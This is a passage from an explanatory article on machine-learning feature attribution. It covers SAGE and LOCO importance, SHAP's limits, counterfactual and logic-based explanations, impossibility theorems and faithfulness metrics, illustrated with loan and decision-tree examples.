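Most users may never encounter the problem, because the standard SAGE software uses marginal removal, which gives x₂ a score of zero. The SAGE paper describes this shortcut as making the results reflect the model's mechanism more and the information in each feature less.

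As with SHAP, both versions are correct, but they measure different things. The conditional score of 1.28 reflects the information x₂ carries about the outcome, while the marginal score is zero because the model does not use x₂.

### Do better models give better importance scores?

Researchers who use importance scores to learn about the world depend on the quality of the model. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested how well several types of model recover the true importance of features. They focused mainly on tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many other tables. Such a network takes the labelled rows of a new table as input, much as a chatbot takes a prompt, and predicts the labels of other rows without further training.

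The researchers simulated 48 scenarios, 50 times each. Each dataset had 200 or 1,000 cases, 10 or 50 features, and a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 within certain pairs of features. One of four types of formula linked the features to the outcome. Some features affected the outcome, some were only correlated with those that did, and 60% were noise. Because the researchers had chosen the formulas, they could calculate the true importance of each feature.

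The table shows the results for the nonlinear formulas. The first three rows give the share of the truly important features that each model ranked at the top. The last row gives the avoidable prediction error as a fraction of the outcome's variance, so lower is better. The boosted trees are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost.

| | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | Boosted trees | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
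| Predictive value of a feature alone | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.77–0.85 | 0.55 |
| LOCO | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.52 |
| Conditional SAGE (10 features only) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.49 |
| Avoidable prediction error | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.20–0.28 | 0.71 |

The two foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, predicted better than the boosted trees but were no better at identifying the important features by LOCO or SAGE. They were somewhat better at ranking features by LOCO. When the outcome depended only on products of features, their rankings had average correlations of 0.734 and 0.755 with the true ranking, compared with 0.651 to 0.710 for the trees. But in one of the hardest scenarios, with such products, 1,000 cases, 50 features and a correlation of 0.9, they found 67% and 57% of the important features, while the trees averaged 75%.

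Their clear lead in the first row may be partly due to the set-up. The researchers tuned the boosted trees once, using all the features, and kept the same settings for models with a single feature, which makes overfitting more likely. When the outcome depended only on products, no feature had any predictive value alone, so every score should have been zero. The absolute values of the trees' scores added up to between 1.7 and 6.5 times the variance of the outcome, compared with 0.07 and 0.32 times for the foundation models. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen acknowledge that separate tuning might narrow the gap.

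All the outcomes were numbers, not classes, and the features followed normal distributions. The SAGE calculations also used the true distribution of the features, which real users would have to estimate. Elastic net did very well when the formula was linear, but with nonlinear formulas it predicted badly and missed about half of the important features. Even with the study's limits, this is a good reason to check how well a model predicts before using its importance scores to learn about the world.

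### How certain is an importance score?

Importance scores vary with the random shuffles, the split between training and test data, and often the random seed used in training. Extra shuffles reduce only the variation from shuffling. To draw conclusions about a training method, researchers need to retrain the model on several random splits. But the training sets then overlap, so the scores are more alike than scores from separate datasets would be, and ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow.

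The xplainfi package can widen the intervals using a correction that Nadeau and Bengio published in 2003. Burk and colleagues recommend this correction with about 15 random splits for permutation importance, but warn that the corrected intervals are still imperfect. They offer no intervals based on SAGE's own variance estimates, because it is unclear how often such intervals would contain the true value. Reyero Lobo and colleagues know of no fully valid significance test for ordinary permutation importance.

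A very small p-value can also be misleading. In the example with four features, x₄ is pure noise. Burk and colleagues trained one random forest with all four features and another without x₄, then compared their errors on the same test data. The LOCO score for x₄ was only 0.004, but its p-value was about 2 × 10⁻³³. The test had detected a tiny difference between those two forests, not a connection between x₄ and the outcome. A test based on conditional permutation with a single forest gave p-values of 0.11 for x₂ and 0.40 for x₄, and extremely small p-values for the two features that matter.

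When a study tests many features, some can look important by chance. With 20 irrelevant features and the usual 5% threshold, an average of one will. Burk and colleagues suggest that exploratory studies can limit the expected share of false discoveries among the features they report. Studies meant to confirm a finding should use a stricter correction that limits the chance of even one false discovery.

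## Does a large attribution mean that the feature decided the outcome?

No, a feature can account for most of a score and still have no effect on the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore treat explaining a score and explaining a decision as different tasks.

A large attribution is even weaker evidence that a feature decided the outcome when a system does more than compare one score with a threshold. A shop might multiply each customer's probability of buying by how much they are likely to spend, then send a promotion to the customers with the highest results. An attribution for the probability of buying would explain only one of the two numbers being multiplied.

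### The largest contribution can have no effect

In one of their examples, a system says yes when this score is at least 1:

A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

The input has all three features switched on (set to 1), so its score is 22. The baseline has all three switched off. The table shows how much each feature adds to the score for each possible order of switching them on.

| Order | A₁ adds | A₂ adds | A₃ adds |
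|---|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| A₁, A₃, A₂ | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| A₂, A₁, A₃ | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| A₂, A₃, A₁ | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| A₃, A₁, A₂ | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| A₃, A₂, A₁ | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | 6 | 6 | 10 |

A₃ has the largest Shapley value, but it never affects the decision. If A₁ or A₂ is on, the score is at least 1 without A₃. If both are off, the score is 0 even with A₃.

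We could run SHAP on the decision instead, counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0. A₃ then gets 0, as it should, and the other two get 0.5 each. But very different rules can produce the same three numbers:

| The system says yes if | SHAP values for the decision | What we must switch off to get a no |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ or A₂ is on | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | A₁ and A₂ together |
| A₁ and A₂ are both on | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Either A₁ or A₂ |
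| All three are on, or only A₁, or only A₂ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Any one of the three |

Under the last rule, A₃ gets an attribution of zero even though switching it off would change the decision. Adding A₃ changes the decision from no to yes in two of the six orders and from yes to no in two others, so its average effect is zero.

### Counterfactual explanations

Fernández-Loría and colleagues prefer to give people the information in the last column. They define a counterfactual explanation as a set of features for which replacing all the values changes the decision, but replacing only some of them does not. The replacement values, such as the averages, are chosen in advance. The software first tries the features whose replacement lowers the score most, adds others until the decision changes, and then drops any that are unnecessary. It treats the decision-making system as a single unit, so the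 system can contain several models.

They compared this approach with SHAP on 71,938 real loans from Lending Club, a platform where people lend to each other. All were three-year loans at 13% interest. They trained a logistic regression on 70% of the loans to predict default from 12 features. A simulated lender then refused any of the remaining applicants whose predicted probability of default was above 23%.

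SHAP ranked the loan amount first for all four refused loans. Loan 1, a request for $28,000, had six counterfactual explanations. Reducing the loan amount, which was $16,122 above average, to the average would have been enough by itself to change the decision. Raising the applicant's income, which was $9,065 below average, to the average would have changed the decision only along with another change, such as a longer credit history. The SHAP values didn't show this difference.

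Loan 4 had the same top features as Loan 1 according to SHAP, but it had 15 counterfactual explanations, and only one of them, the loan amount by itself, was also on Loan 1's list. When only the loan amount and the income could change, SHAP gave each a value of 0.5, and changing either one was enough to get the loan. With the lender's threshold lowered by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant had to change both, but the SHAP values were still 0.5 each. These two cases match the "or" and "and" rules from the table, but with real applicants' data.

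### What counterfactual explanations cost

Fifteen explanations are too many to show most applicants. To choose among them, Fernández-Loría and colleagues let the user assign a penalty to changing each feature. For example, if a system predicts that a man is at high risk of a heart attack, an infinite penalty for changing his sex rules out the explanation that his risk would be lower if he were a woman.

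The replacement values matter at least as much. An average applicant may be a poor comparison for a 20-year-old student, who could hardly have a long credit history. The researchers therefore also predicted each feature from the applicant's other features, using a model fitted to approved applicants. For Loan 1, the gap in loan amount shrank from $16,122 to $123 and the gap in income grew from $9,065 to $32,568, which left income as the only explanation for the refusal.

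They took the small gap to mean that such amounts are common among similar applicants. I doubt this, because the monthly payment was one of the features used to predict the amount. When every loan has the same length and interest rate, the payment determines the amount almost exactly, so the gap would be small for almost any applicant.

The link between payment and amount also causes problems with averages. The first explanation for Loan 1 cuts the amount by $16,122 but keeps the monthly payment for $28,000, and such a loan could not exist in this dataset. Counterfactual explanations, like SHAP values, can therefore depend on unrealistic inputs.

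### Features that guarantee the outcome

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva have developed a more radical objection since 2023, which they summarise in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026). They argue that SHAP can assign a score of zero to the only feature that matters, and that this makes its theory unsound.

In logic-based explanation, a set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the same class, whatever values the other features take. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if we removed any feature from it. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. If A₁ and A₂ are both true, each is an abductive explanation by itself under the rule "A₁ or A₂", whereas the only abductive explanation under "A₁ and A₂" contains both.

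The main counterexample comes from *Explainability is Not a Game*, an article from 2024. A small decision tree predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up:

- An honours student gets a prediction of 1.
- Any other arts student gets 7 if they come from an urban home and 4 if they don't.
- Everyone else gets 0.

The input (1, 1, 2) represents an honours student who has an urban home and studies science. Honours status alone guarantees a prediction of 1, so it is the only relevant feature. But if all 12 combinations of feature values are equally common, SHAP assigns 0 to honours status, 0.083 to the urban home and −0.5 to science.

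The calculation for honours status shows how this happens:

| What we already know | Expected number | After learning of honours status | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.42 | 1 | −0.42 | 1/3 |
| Urban home | 1.67 | 1 | −0.67 | 1/6 |
| Science | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 1/6 |
| Urban home and science | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 1/3 |

Learning that a student has honours status lowers the expected number if they might otherwise be one of the busy arts students, but raises it if we already know that they study science. When weighted, these changes cancel exactly.

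### Is this a flaw in SHAP?

The average prediction is 1.42, and this student's prediction is 1. SHAP divides the difference among the features. Science accounts for most of the fall because it rules out the predictions of 4 and 7. This correctly explains why the expected prediction fell, but not what guaranteed a prediction of 1.

The result also depends on the numbers assigned to the classes. If the busy arts students take up 2 and 3 activities instead of 4 and 7, honours status gets 0.28, the urban home 0.03 and science −0.22, so honours status comes first. This dependence makes sense when the classes are counts. If they were names, such as "cat" and "dog", their average would mean nothing, and people would normally run SHAP on the score for one class. In this tree, the score for class 1 is 1 for honours students and 0 for everyone else. SHAP then gives honours status 0.5 and the other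 two features 0, so the tree is no longer a counterexample.

That reply doesn't work for every example. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes a decision tree with only two classes, 0 and 1. It predicts class 1 if the first of four yes/no features is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. An input of all zeros gets class 0, and the last three zeros guarantee this, so the first feature is irrelevant. SHAP still gives it the largest value, 0.172, compared with −0.120 for each of the others.

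The signs of the values help explain this. When the first feature is 0, the chance of class 1 doubles from 3/16 to 3/8, so the feature's positive value counts against the actual outcome. A reader would think the feature decided the outcome only if they ranked the features by size and ignored the signs. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that the feature plays no part in keeping or changing the class, whatever the sign of its value. They also found functions where an irrelevant feature had a larger value than a relevant one with the same sign.

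Of all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features, 61.7% have at least one input for which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one. This figure makes the problem look more common than it is, because a function counts even if only one of its 16 inputs is affected. The problem occurs in 105,184 of the 1,048,544 combinations of function and input, or about 10%. Most of these functions are also arbitrary tables of zeros and ones that nobody would train a classifier to produce.

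*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) reports the problem in published classifiers too. It occurs for 151 of the 768 possible inputs to a decision tree that diagnoses a disease, and for 82 of the 486 possible inputs to a textbook tree that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe. In five decision diagrams built from public datasets, the rate was between 11.5% and 33.3%.

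One patient from the disease tree example illustrates the disagreement. The tree predicts the disease for anyone over five who lives in a rural area, which includes this patient. The patient has no petechiae (small spots on the skin), and SHAP gives this a value of −0.143, larger in size than the 0.045 for living in a rural area. According to the tree, the absence of spots makes the disease less likely in general, but it is logically irrelevant here because this patient would get the same prediction with spots. A doctor might want to know both facts.

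Huang and Marques-Silva consider the reply that SHAP and relevance measure different things. They say it would "mystify" them if anyone could give such SHAP values a meaning that did not mislead people. They also quote an early paper on Shapley explanations, in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko promised that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get a contribution of 0.

The quotation is awkward for anyone who reads "influence" in the everyday sense. In the Shapley axiom, a feature has no influence only if it never changes the expected score, whatever else we know. The absence of spots does change the expected score, so the axiom holds. I think the objection works against reading SHAP values as a list of what decided the outcome, but not against using SHAP to divide up a score.

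Relevance also has weaknesses as a measure of importance. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) acknowledges that irrelevance is a demanding condition. A feature that changes the class for one combination of values in a million can be just as relevant as one that changes it for half of them. The guarantee also covers every possible combination, including those that never occur in practice.

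### Regression and continuous models

Létoffé and colleagues answer the criticism about class numbers with models whose outputs are quantities. In the simplest model, the output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, the output is 1.5 if x₂ = 1 and −0.5 if x₂ = 0. At the input (1, 1), the value of x₁ alone guarantees the output of 1, but SHAP gives x₁ an attribution of 0 and x₂ an attribution of 0.25.

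The cause is the same as with the students, except that the labels can't be at fault this time. Learning that x₁ = 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1 if we know nothing else, but lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if we already know x₂. The SHAP values still correctly add up to 0.25, the difference between the output and its average, but a reader could easily take x₁'s SHAP value of zero to mean that x₁ doesn't matter.

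*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the argument to continuous functions, including some whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the input. In one of these, SHAP gives 0 to the feature that determines the output and 0.5 to the other. Almost any change to a continuous input changes the output slightly, so the researchers have to choose a tolerance, and they use one below 0.25. With a tolerance of 2, fixing the other feature would also keep the output close enough, and both features would be relevant. Relevance in a regression model therefore depends on the user's choice of tolerance, much as a contribution depends on the baseline.

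### Corrected SHAP scores

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes keeping Shapley's formula but changing the value it divides among the features. A set of features is worth 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. For the honours student, every set that contains honours status is worth 1 and every other set is worth 0, so the corrected score is 1 for honours status and 0 for each of the other two features. With this change, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant, and renaming the classes doesn't affect the scores.

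The corrected scores can't be negative, because an outcome guaranteed by some features stays guaranteed when more features are known. The scores therefore can't show that a feature counted against the outcome, as the absence of spots did.

Deciding whether a feature is relevant can also take a lot of computation. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) points to a family of logical circuits for which exact SHAP values are quick to compute but deciding relevance is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Relevance is easy to decide for a single decision tree.

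*The Explanation Game* (2025) introduced nuSHAP, a program that estimates the corrected scores by sampling. For complex models, it checks whether a set of features is sufficient only on a sample of inputs, so an input outside the sample could break the guarantee. The choice of sample matters a lot, because a table of finely measured data may have no other row that matches the input on even one feature. Every feature would then seem sufficient by itself, and all would get equal scores.

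Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on eleven datasets, using models from logistic regression to an image network, and gave both programs the same samples. They scored the agreement between the two feature rankings from 0 to 1, based mainly on the top few features. Average agreement was 0 for images of handwritten digits and below 0.25 for about half of the datasets, but it was 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers. The researchers' summary, "essentially no correlation", is therefore too strong. Low agreement also doesn't show which program is better, since the two measure different things. nuSHAP was faster on six of the datasets, including the digits, where it took 49 seconds on average and SHAP took 281.

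Some other researchers accept the objection. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on explaining the answers to database queries, calls it very natural to require that irrelevant items get zero credit, and suggests other measures based on the Shapley value that meet this requirement. Defenders of SHAP tend to point to its usefulness. Two researchers, He and Shaposhnik, justify using it by its "demonstrated effectiveness" and its role in discoveries published in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues, who quote them, reply that popularity can't establish rigour, and want the most significant of those findings reassessed.

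The corrected scores don't solve the refused applicant's problem either. They are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 both for the system that outputs yes if A₁ or A₂ is on and for the system that needs both. They improve on SHAP for the last rule in that table, where each of the three features gets a third. But an applicant who wants to know whether one change would be enough still needs a counterfactual explanation.

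## Can an attribution predict what happens when the input changes?

An applicant who learns that their income added 4 points to their predicted risk will probably expect a higher income to lower it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such forecasts can't be trusted in general. For a family of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, any rule that turns attributions into forecasts will do no better than random guessing on some models.

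### A contribution that points the wrong way

Suppose a model has one feature, x, and its score is |x|, the size of x without its sign. If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average score is 0.5. At x = 0.1 the score is 0.1, so the contribution of x is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. Raising x to 0.2 raises the score to 0.2, and lowering x to 0 lowers the score to 0. The negative contribution therefore doesn't mean that a lower x would raise the score.

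With only one feature, every method that satisfies completeness assigns it the whole difference between the score and the average score, which is −0.4 for this baseline. That number is correct, but the average depends mostly on inputs far from 0.1.

As in the earlier loan example, an attribution's sign can flip when only the baseline changes. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses the score x₁ − x₂². Raising x₂ from 4 lowers this score, but the Shapley value of x₂ at that point is −3 if the data are spread evenly between 2 and 5, and +12 if the range is 2 to 8.

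### The theorem

Suppose we want to know whether the score would rise if x went up a little, and we apply some test to the attribution. The test might be "answer yes if the contribution is positive", or something far more complicated. Bilodeau and colleagues judge a test by two numbers:

- **Sensitivity** is the lowest probability of a yes among all the models for which yes is the right answer.
- **Specificity** is the lowest probability of a no among all the models for which no is the right answer.

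These statistical terms are familiar from medical testing, but here they refer to the worst case. "Sensitivity" in this sense is unrelated to the slope of a score or to the axioms of the same name.

Someone who ignores the attribution and says yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. For any such guesser, the two numbers add up to 1. By the theorem, they never add up to more than 1 for any test based on a complete and linear attribution method, provided the models under consideration include piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks can easily produce these functions, whose graphs are made of straight segments.

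The proof relies on changing the model far from the input. Keep the score at |x| between −0.5 and 0.5, but let it follow a different slope from there outwards:

| Slope beyond ±0.5, moving outwards | Average score | Contribution at x = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original model) | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| −2.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| −5.4 | −0.3 | +0.4 |

All three models behave identically around 0.1, but the contribution is negative in one, zero in another and positive in the third. We can produce any contribution by choosing the outer slope.

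The same construction works for a model with the opposite behaviour. Let the score be 0.2 − |x| between −0.5 and 0.5, and outside that range let it rise with a slope of 5.4 as x moves further from 0. At x = 0.1 this model has a score of 0.1 and a contribution of −0.4, like the original, but raising x lowers the score. A test that takes the contribution as its input gets −0.4 from both models, so it returns yes for both with the same probability, p. Its sensitivity is then at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p, so their sum is at most 1.

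With several features, we can use a model that sums a separate function of each feature. Each feature's contribution then depends only on its own function, which we can adjust as before. This requires some baseline inputs to lie outside the region we want to leave unchanged, as the average applicant and the all-black image usually do.

An attribution can't answer other questions about nearby inputs either. We could flatten the score around 0.1, so that small changes to x had no effect, and still give x a contribution of −0.4.

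### Do ordinary models behave like this?

The theorem rules out only a worst-case guarantee. It shows that any given test fails on some models, but trained classifiers might rarely be among them. It also assumes that the user knows only the model's class and the attribution.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved, however, that the sign of the contribution often misleads even for polynomials as simple as axⁿ − x. For x³ − x, with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average score is 0, so the contribution is the score itself. At 0.9 and −0.9 the slopes are the same but the contributions have opposite signs, so one of the signs must be misleading. The same is true of every pair x and −x, so the sign is wrong for half of all inputs. For x² − x, with the same inputs, it is wrong about 62% of the time.

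They also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks and 20 test inputs per dataset. One task was recourse, or finding how to change a feature to get a better score. The other was detecting spurious features, which in practice means checking whether the model responds to a feature it should ignore. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance. Simpler methods that use only the neighbourhood of the input did better on some tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images. Twenty inputs per dataset is a small sample, so these experiments support the theorem but don't show how often attributions mislead people in general.

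*From Explaining to Enabling* (2026) describes a model that predicts a building's loss ratio, the share of the premiums that the insurer will pay out in claims. One policyholder had a predicted ratio of 0.40, against an average of 0.32. A search for counterfactual explanations found four sets of changes that would lower the prediction to between 0.17 and 0.34. The SHAP list gave little sign of this. It contained four features that the policyholder could change, and their contributions added up to about −0.002.

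SHAP identified the right feature, since the basement type had the largest contribution of the four and three of the four recommendations changed it. But its contribution was −0.041, so a reader going by the sign would not have changed the basement type.

### When an attribution does predict

The gradient does not satisfy completeness, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it correctly predicts the effect of very small changes, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients may still fail to. But it is hard to know how small the change must be. For |x| at x = 0.1, the slope is 1, which correctly predicts the result of lowering x by up to 0.1. Lowering x by 0.4 instead raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3, which can't be predicted from the slope alone.

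The theorem covers only the marginal version of SHAP, not the conditional one. But the two versions are identical when a model has a single feature, as in the |x| example, so conditional removal doesn't help there.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what a user must already know about a model for an explanation to reveal anything more. They start with all the models the user considers possible and keep those that give the observed score at the input. They then check whether the explanation narrows down how the remaining models could behave on a random sample of other inputs. If it never does, they call the explanation uninformative.

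By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, even if its steepness is limited. For example, a risk score might fall steadily with income overall but have small ripples of a thousandth of a point, so the slope at one exact income could be almost anything within that limit. Gradients become informative if there is also a limit on how fast the slope can change.

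SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Apart from the overall average, an input's SHAP values depend only on the scores of inputs that share at least one exact feature value with it. If incomes are recorded finely enough, only one applicant in the sample has an income of exactly 40,127.35. A deep enough tree can treat that income as a special case and give the applicant any SHAP values without changing anyone else's score.

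This remains true even if the model adds up one tree per feature. Such models are the easiest case for SHAP, because each SHAP value is exactly the height of that feature's curve above its average. But if the curve can jump anywhere, we can't infer its height at one point from its height at another. Explaining finitely many more inputs doesn't help either.

SHAP becomes informative once the user knows a limit on the tree's depth, but the user may still learn very little from it. A limit of 30 allows about a billion different scores, and an explanation counts as informative if it rules out even a small part of the possible behaviour. Günther and colleagues accept this, and describe being informative as necessary for a good explanation but far from sufficient. They also say that uninformative explanations can be useful, because somebody debugging a model can follow up a hint that turns out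 to be wrong. They object to high-stakes uses where people take the hint as a fact. The negative results also concern what a user can conclude with certainty. A user who thinks that bizarre models are merely unlikely could still learn something from an explanation, and the framework doesn't yet measure how much.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) quantifies the role of simplicity. If a method is complete and linear and gives zero to features the model ignores, its attributions for a smooth model must equal the slope times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. Under mild conditions, the model's greatest curvature, meaning how fast its slopes can change, limits the size of that remainder.

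For example, suppose an applicant earns 20,000 less than the baseline, the effect of income doesn't depend on the other features, and income contributes 4 points of risk. Over that gap, risk falls by an average of 2 points per 10,000 of income. If we also know that this rate changes by at most 0.5 points with each 10,000, the rate at the applicant's own income must be between 1.5 and 2.5 points, so a small raise is certain to lower the risk.

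Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the axioms are too restrictive and propose keeping only linearity. They build attributions from very simple functions, and one version scores each feature by the height of its partial dependence curve at the input. This method drops completeness, so the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to it, but the height of a curve at one point still doesn't show whether the curve is rising.

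### No method is best everywhere

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular attribution methods all fit a linear model to the classifier, which offers a way to see what each method can predict. The methods differ in the altered inputs they use and in whether they match the classifier's scores or its slopes.

| Method | Altered inputs | What it matches |
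|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The input plus a vanishingly small amount of noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus normally distributed noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | The input plus normally distributed noise | Scores |
| Gradient times input | The input scaled down very slightly | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | The input multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
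| LIME | Copies with features switched off, with more weight on close copies | Scores |
| KernelSHAP | Copies with features switched off, with Shapley weights | Scores |
| Occlusion | Copies that differ by one feature at a time | Scores |

From this they derive a "no free lunch" theorem. The simple model that comes closest to the classifier over all possible inputs has a largest error, d. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its error is at least d in some other neighbourhood.

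If the score is |x| and x runs from −1 to 1, the best straight-line approximation is y = 0.5, which is wrong by up to 0.5. Every other line is wrong by more than that somewhere. The gradient at 0.1 gives the line y = x, which matches the score exactly from 0 to 1 but predicts −1 at x = −1, where the score is 1. If the classifier is itself linear, d is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere.

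The theorem is close to common sense, since a simple model that can't fit the whole classifier has to fail somewhere. But it usefully implies that nobody can name the best method without saying which changes to the input they care about.

Han and colleagues showed this with a network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 economic and health statistics. They took 100 test cases and altered the features that each method ranked lowest. If the ranking is good, this should hardly affect the prediction. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when the features were replaced with zeros, but the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when random noise was added instead. Data on home-equity loans gave similar results.

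For continuous features, they recommend the gradient, SmoothGrad or C-LIME, because these recover the weights of a linear model, while the other methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. This suits people who want to predict the effect of small changes to the input, but not those who want each feature's contribution to the output.

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that no single attribution method, even one designed for forecasting, can always point towards a helpful change and also vary smoothly with the input. Suppose a bank approves anyone for whom |x| is at least 1, and people can change x by at most 1. Someone at 0.1 must raise x to be approved, and someone at −0.1 must lower it. An attribution that varies smoothly must be zero somewhere between them, where it gives no direction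 even though a person there could still get approval. As one solution, Fokkema and colleagues suggest reporting several attributions instead of one.

### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can run the classifier can more simply change the input and see how the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this once the user has stated the question precisely. They calculate how many runs such a test needs. One of their examples needs 20,000, about a tenth of the earlier figure for exact SHAP values with ten features.

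*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) applies this idea to lending. US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons, and many lenders list the features with the largest SHAP or LIME values. The paper instead gives each feature a responsiveness score, the share of possible changes to that feature alone that would reverse the decision. In one example, an applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would reverse the decision, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it at will.

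One study used 5,842 applications for home-equity credit to test the usual practice of listing the top four features for each rejected applicant. With a logistic regression, 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists contained no feature that could reverse the decision by itself.

Those figures partly reflect the model, because only 41.0% of rejected applicants could reverse the decision by changing one feature. Another 36.8% had to change at least two, and 22.2% could not reverse it. Among the applicants with a single-feature solution, SHAP therefore listed one for about 55%, and LIME for about 18%. Leaving out features that nobody can change, such as age, raised SHAP's share to about 72%.

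Querying the model also shows how far to change a feature and in which direction. For a different dataset, Cheon and colleagues trained an XGBoost model and tried 500 random changes to each feature that an applicant could alter. If 1% of the possible changes to a feature led to approval, the chance of missing all of them would be about 0.7%. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would approve them if they cut this to 66% or to below 50%, but not if they cut it to 55%.

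Direct queries cover only the changes that somebody thinks to test, and the number of combinations grows quickly when several features change together. The person running them must also exclude impossible changes, such as an applicant getting younger. Applicants usually can't run the bank's model themselves, so they depend on the bank to run the queries and report the results. Some results would be awkward to put in a letter. For example, one applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 could get the loan by earning at least 581 less, but not by earning more.

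## How is faithfulness tested, and what have the tests found?

The correct attribution for a trained network is unknown, so researchers test attributions indirectly. Most tests compare what an attribution implies with what the classifier does when its input changes. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that counted more than 400 measures of explanation quality. A handful are common, and even these often give conflicting results.

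### Removing and restoring features

Let s(x) be the classifier's score for the class it chose, and R the set of features that an explanation picks out, usually the few with the highest attributions. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two tests for text classifiers in *ERASER* (2020):

- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)
- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Suppose a filter gives an email a spam score of 0.9, and the explanation picks out the words "free" and "winner". If removing them lowers the score to 0.3, comprehensiveness is the drop of 0.6. If keeping only those two words gives a score of 0.8, sufficiency is the drop of 0.1. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency, because a small drop in the second test means that the words are enough.

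Both results depend on how many features R contains. Deletion and insertion curves avoid that choice by going through the whole ranking. For deletion, the software removes the highest-ranked feature, then the next, and plots the score as it falls. For insertion, it starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the features in the same order. If Sₖ is the set of the k highest-ranked features out of d, the curves boil down to two numbers:

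- Deletion = the average of s(x without Sₖ) for k = 0 to d (lower is better)
- Insertion = the average of s(Sₖ alone) for k = 0 to d (higher is better)

These four tests use only the order of the features, so multiplying every attribution by ten would change nothing. Infidelity, from Yeh and colleagues' *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (2019), also tests the numbers themselves. It subtracts an amount Iᵢ from each feature and treats the attributions φᵢ as a forecast of how far the score will fall:

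Infidelity = the average of [Σᵢ φᵢIᵢ − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

If a feature has an attribution of 2 and the test lowers the feature's value by 3, the predicted fall in the score is 6. If the score falls by 5, the squared error is 1.

### Three tests, three winners

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of the three tests, infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders.

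Their example is a classifier with four features, all switched on, and a score of 20. Switching off feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the score to 8, 17, 18 or 19, respectively. With only two features on, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. With fewer than two on, it is 0. The table compares three explanations. The infidelity test here switches off one feature at a time, and the deletion and insertion columns are calculated from the same scores.

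| Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low) | Comprehensiveness (high) | Deletion (low) | Insertion (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 | **6.8** | 8.0 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 | 8.4 | **9.2** |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** | 7.8 | 8.6 |

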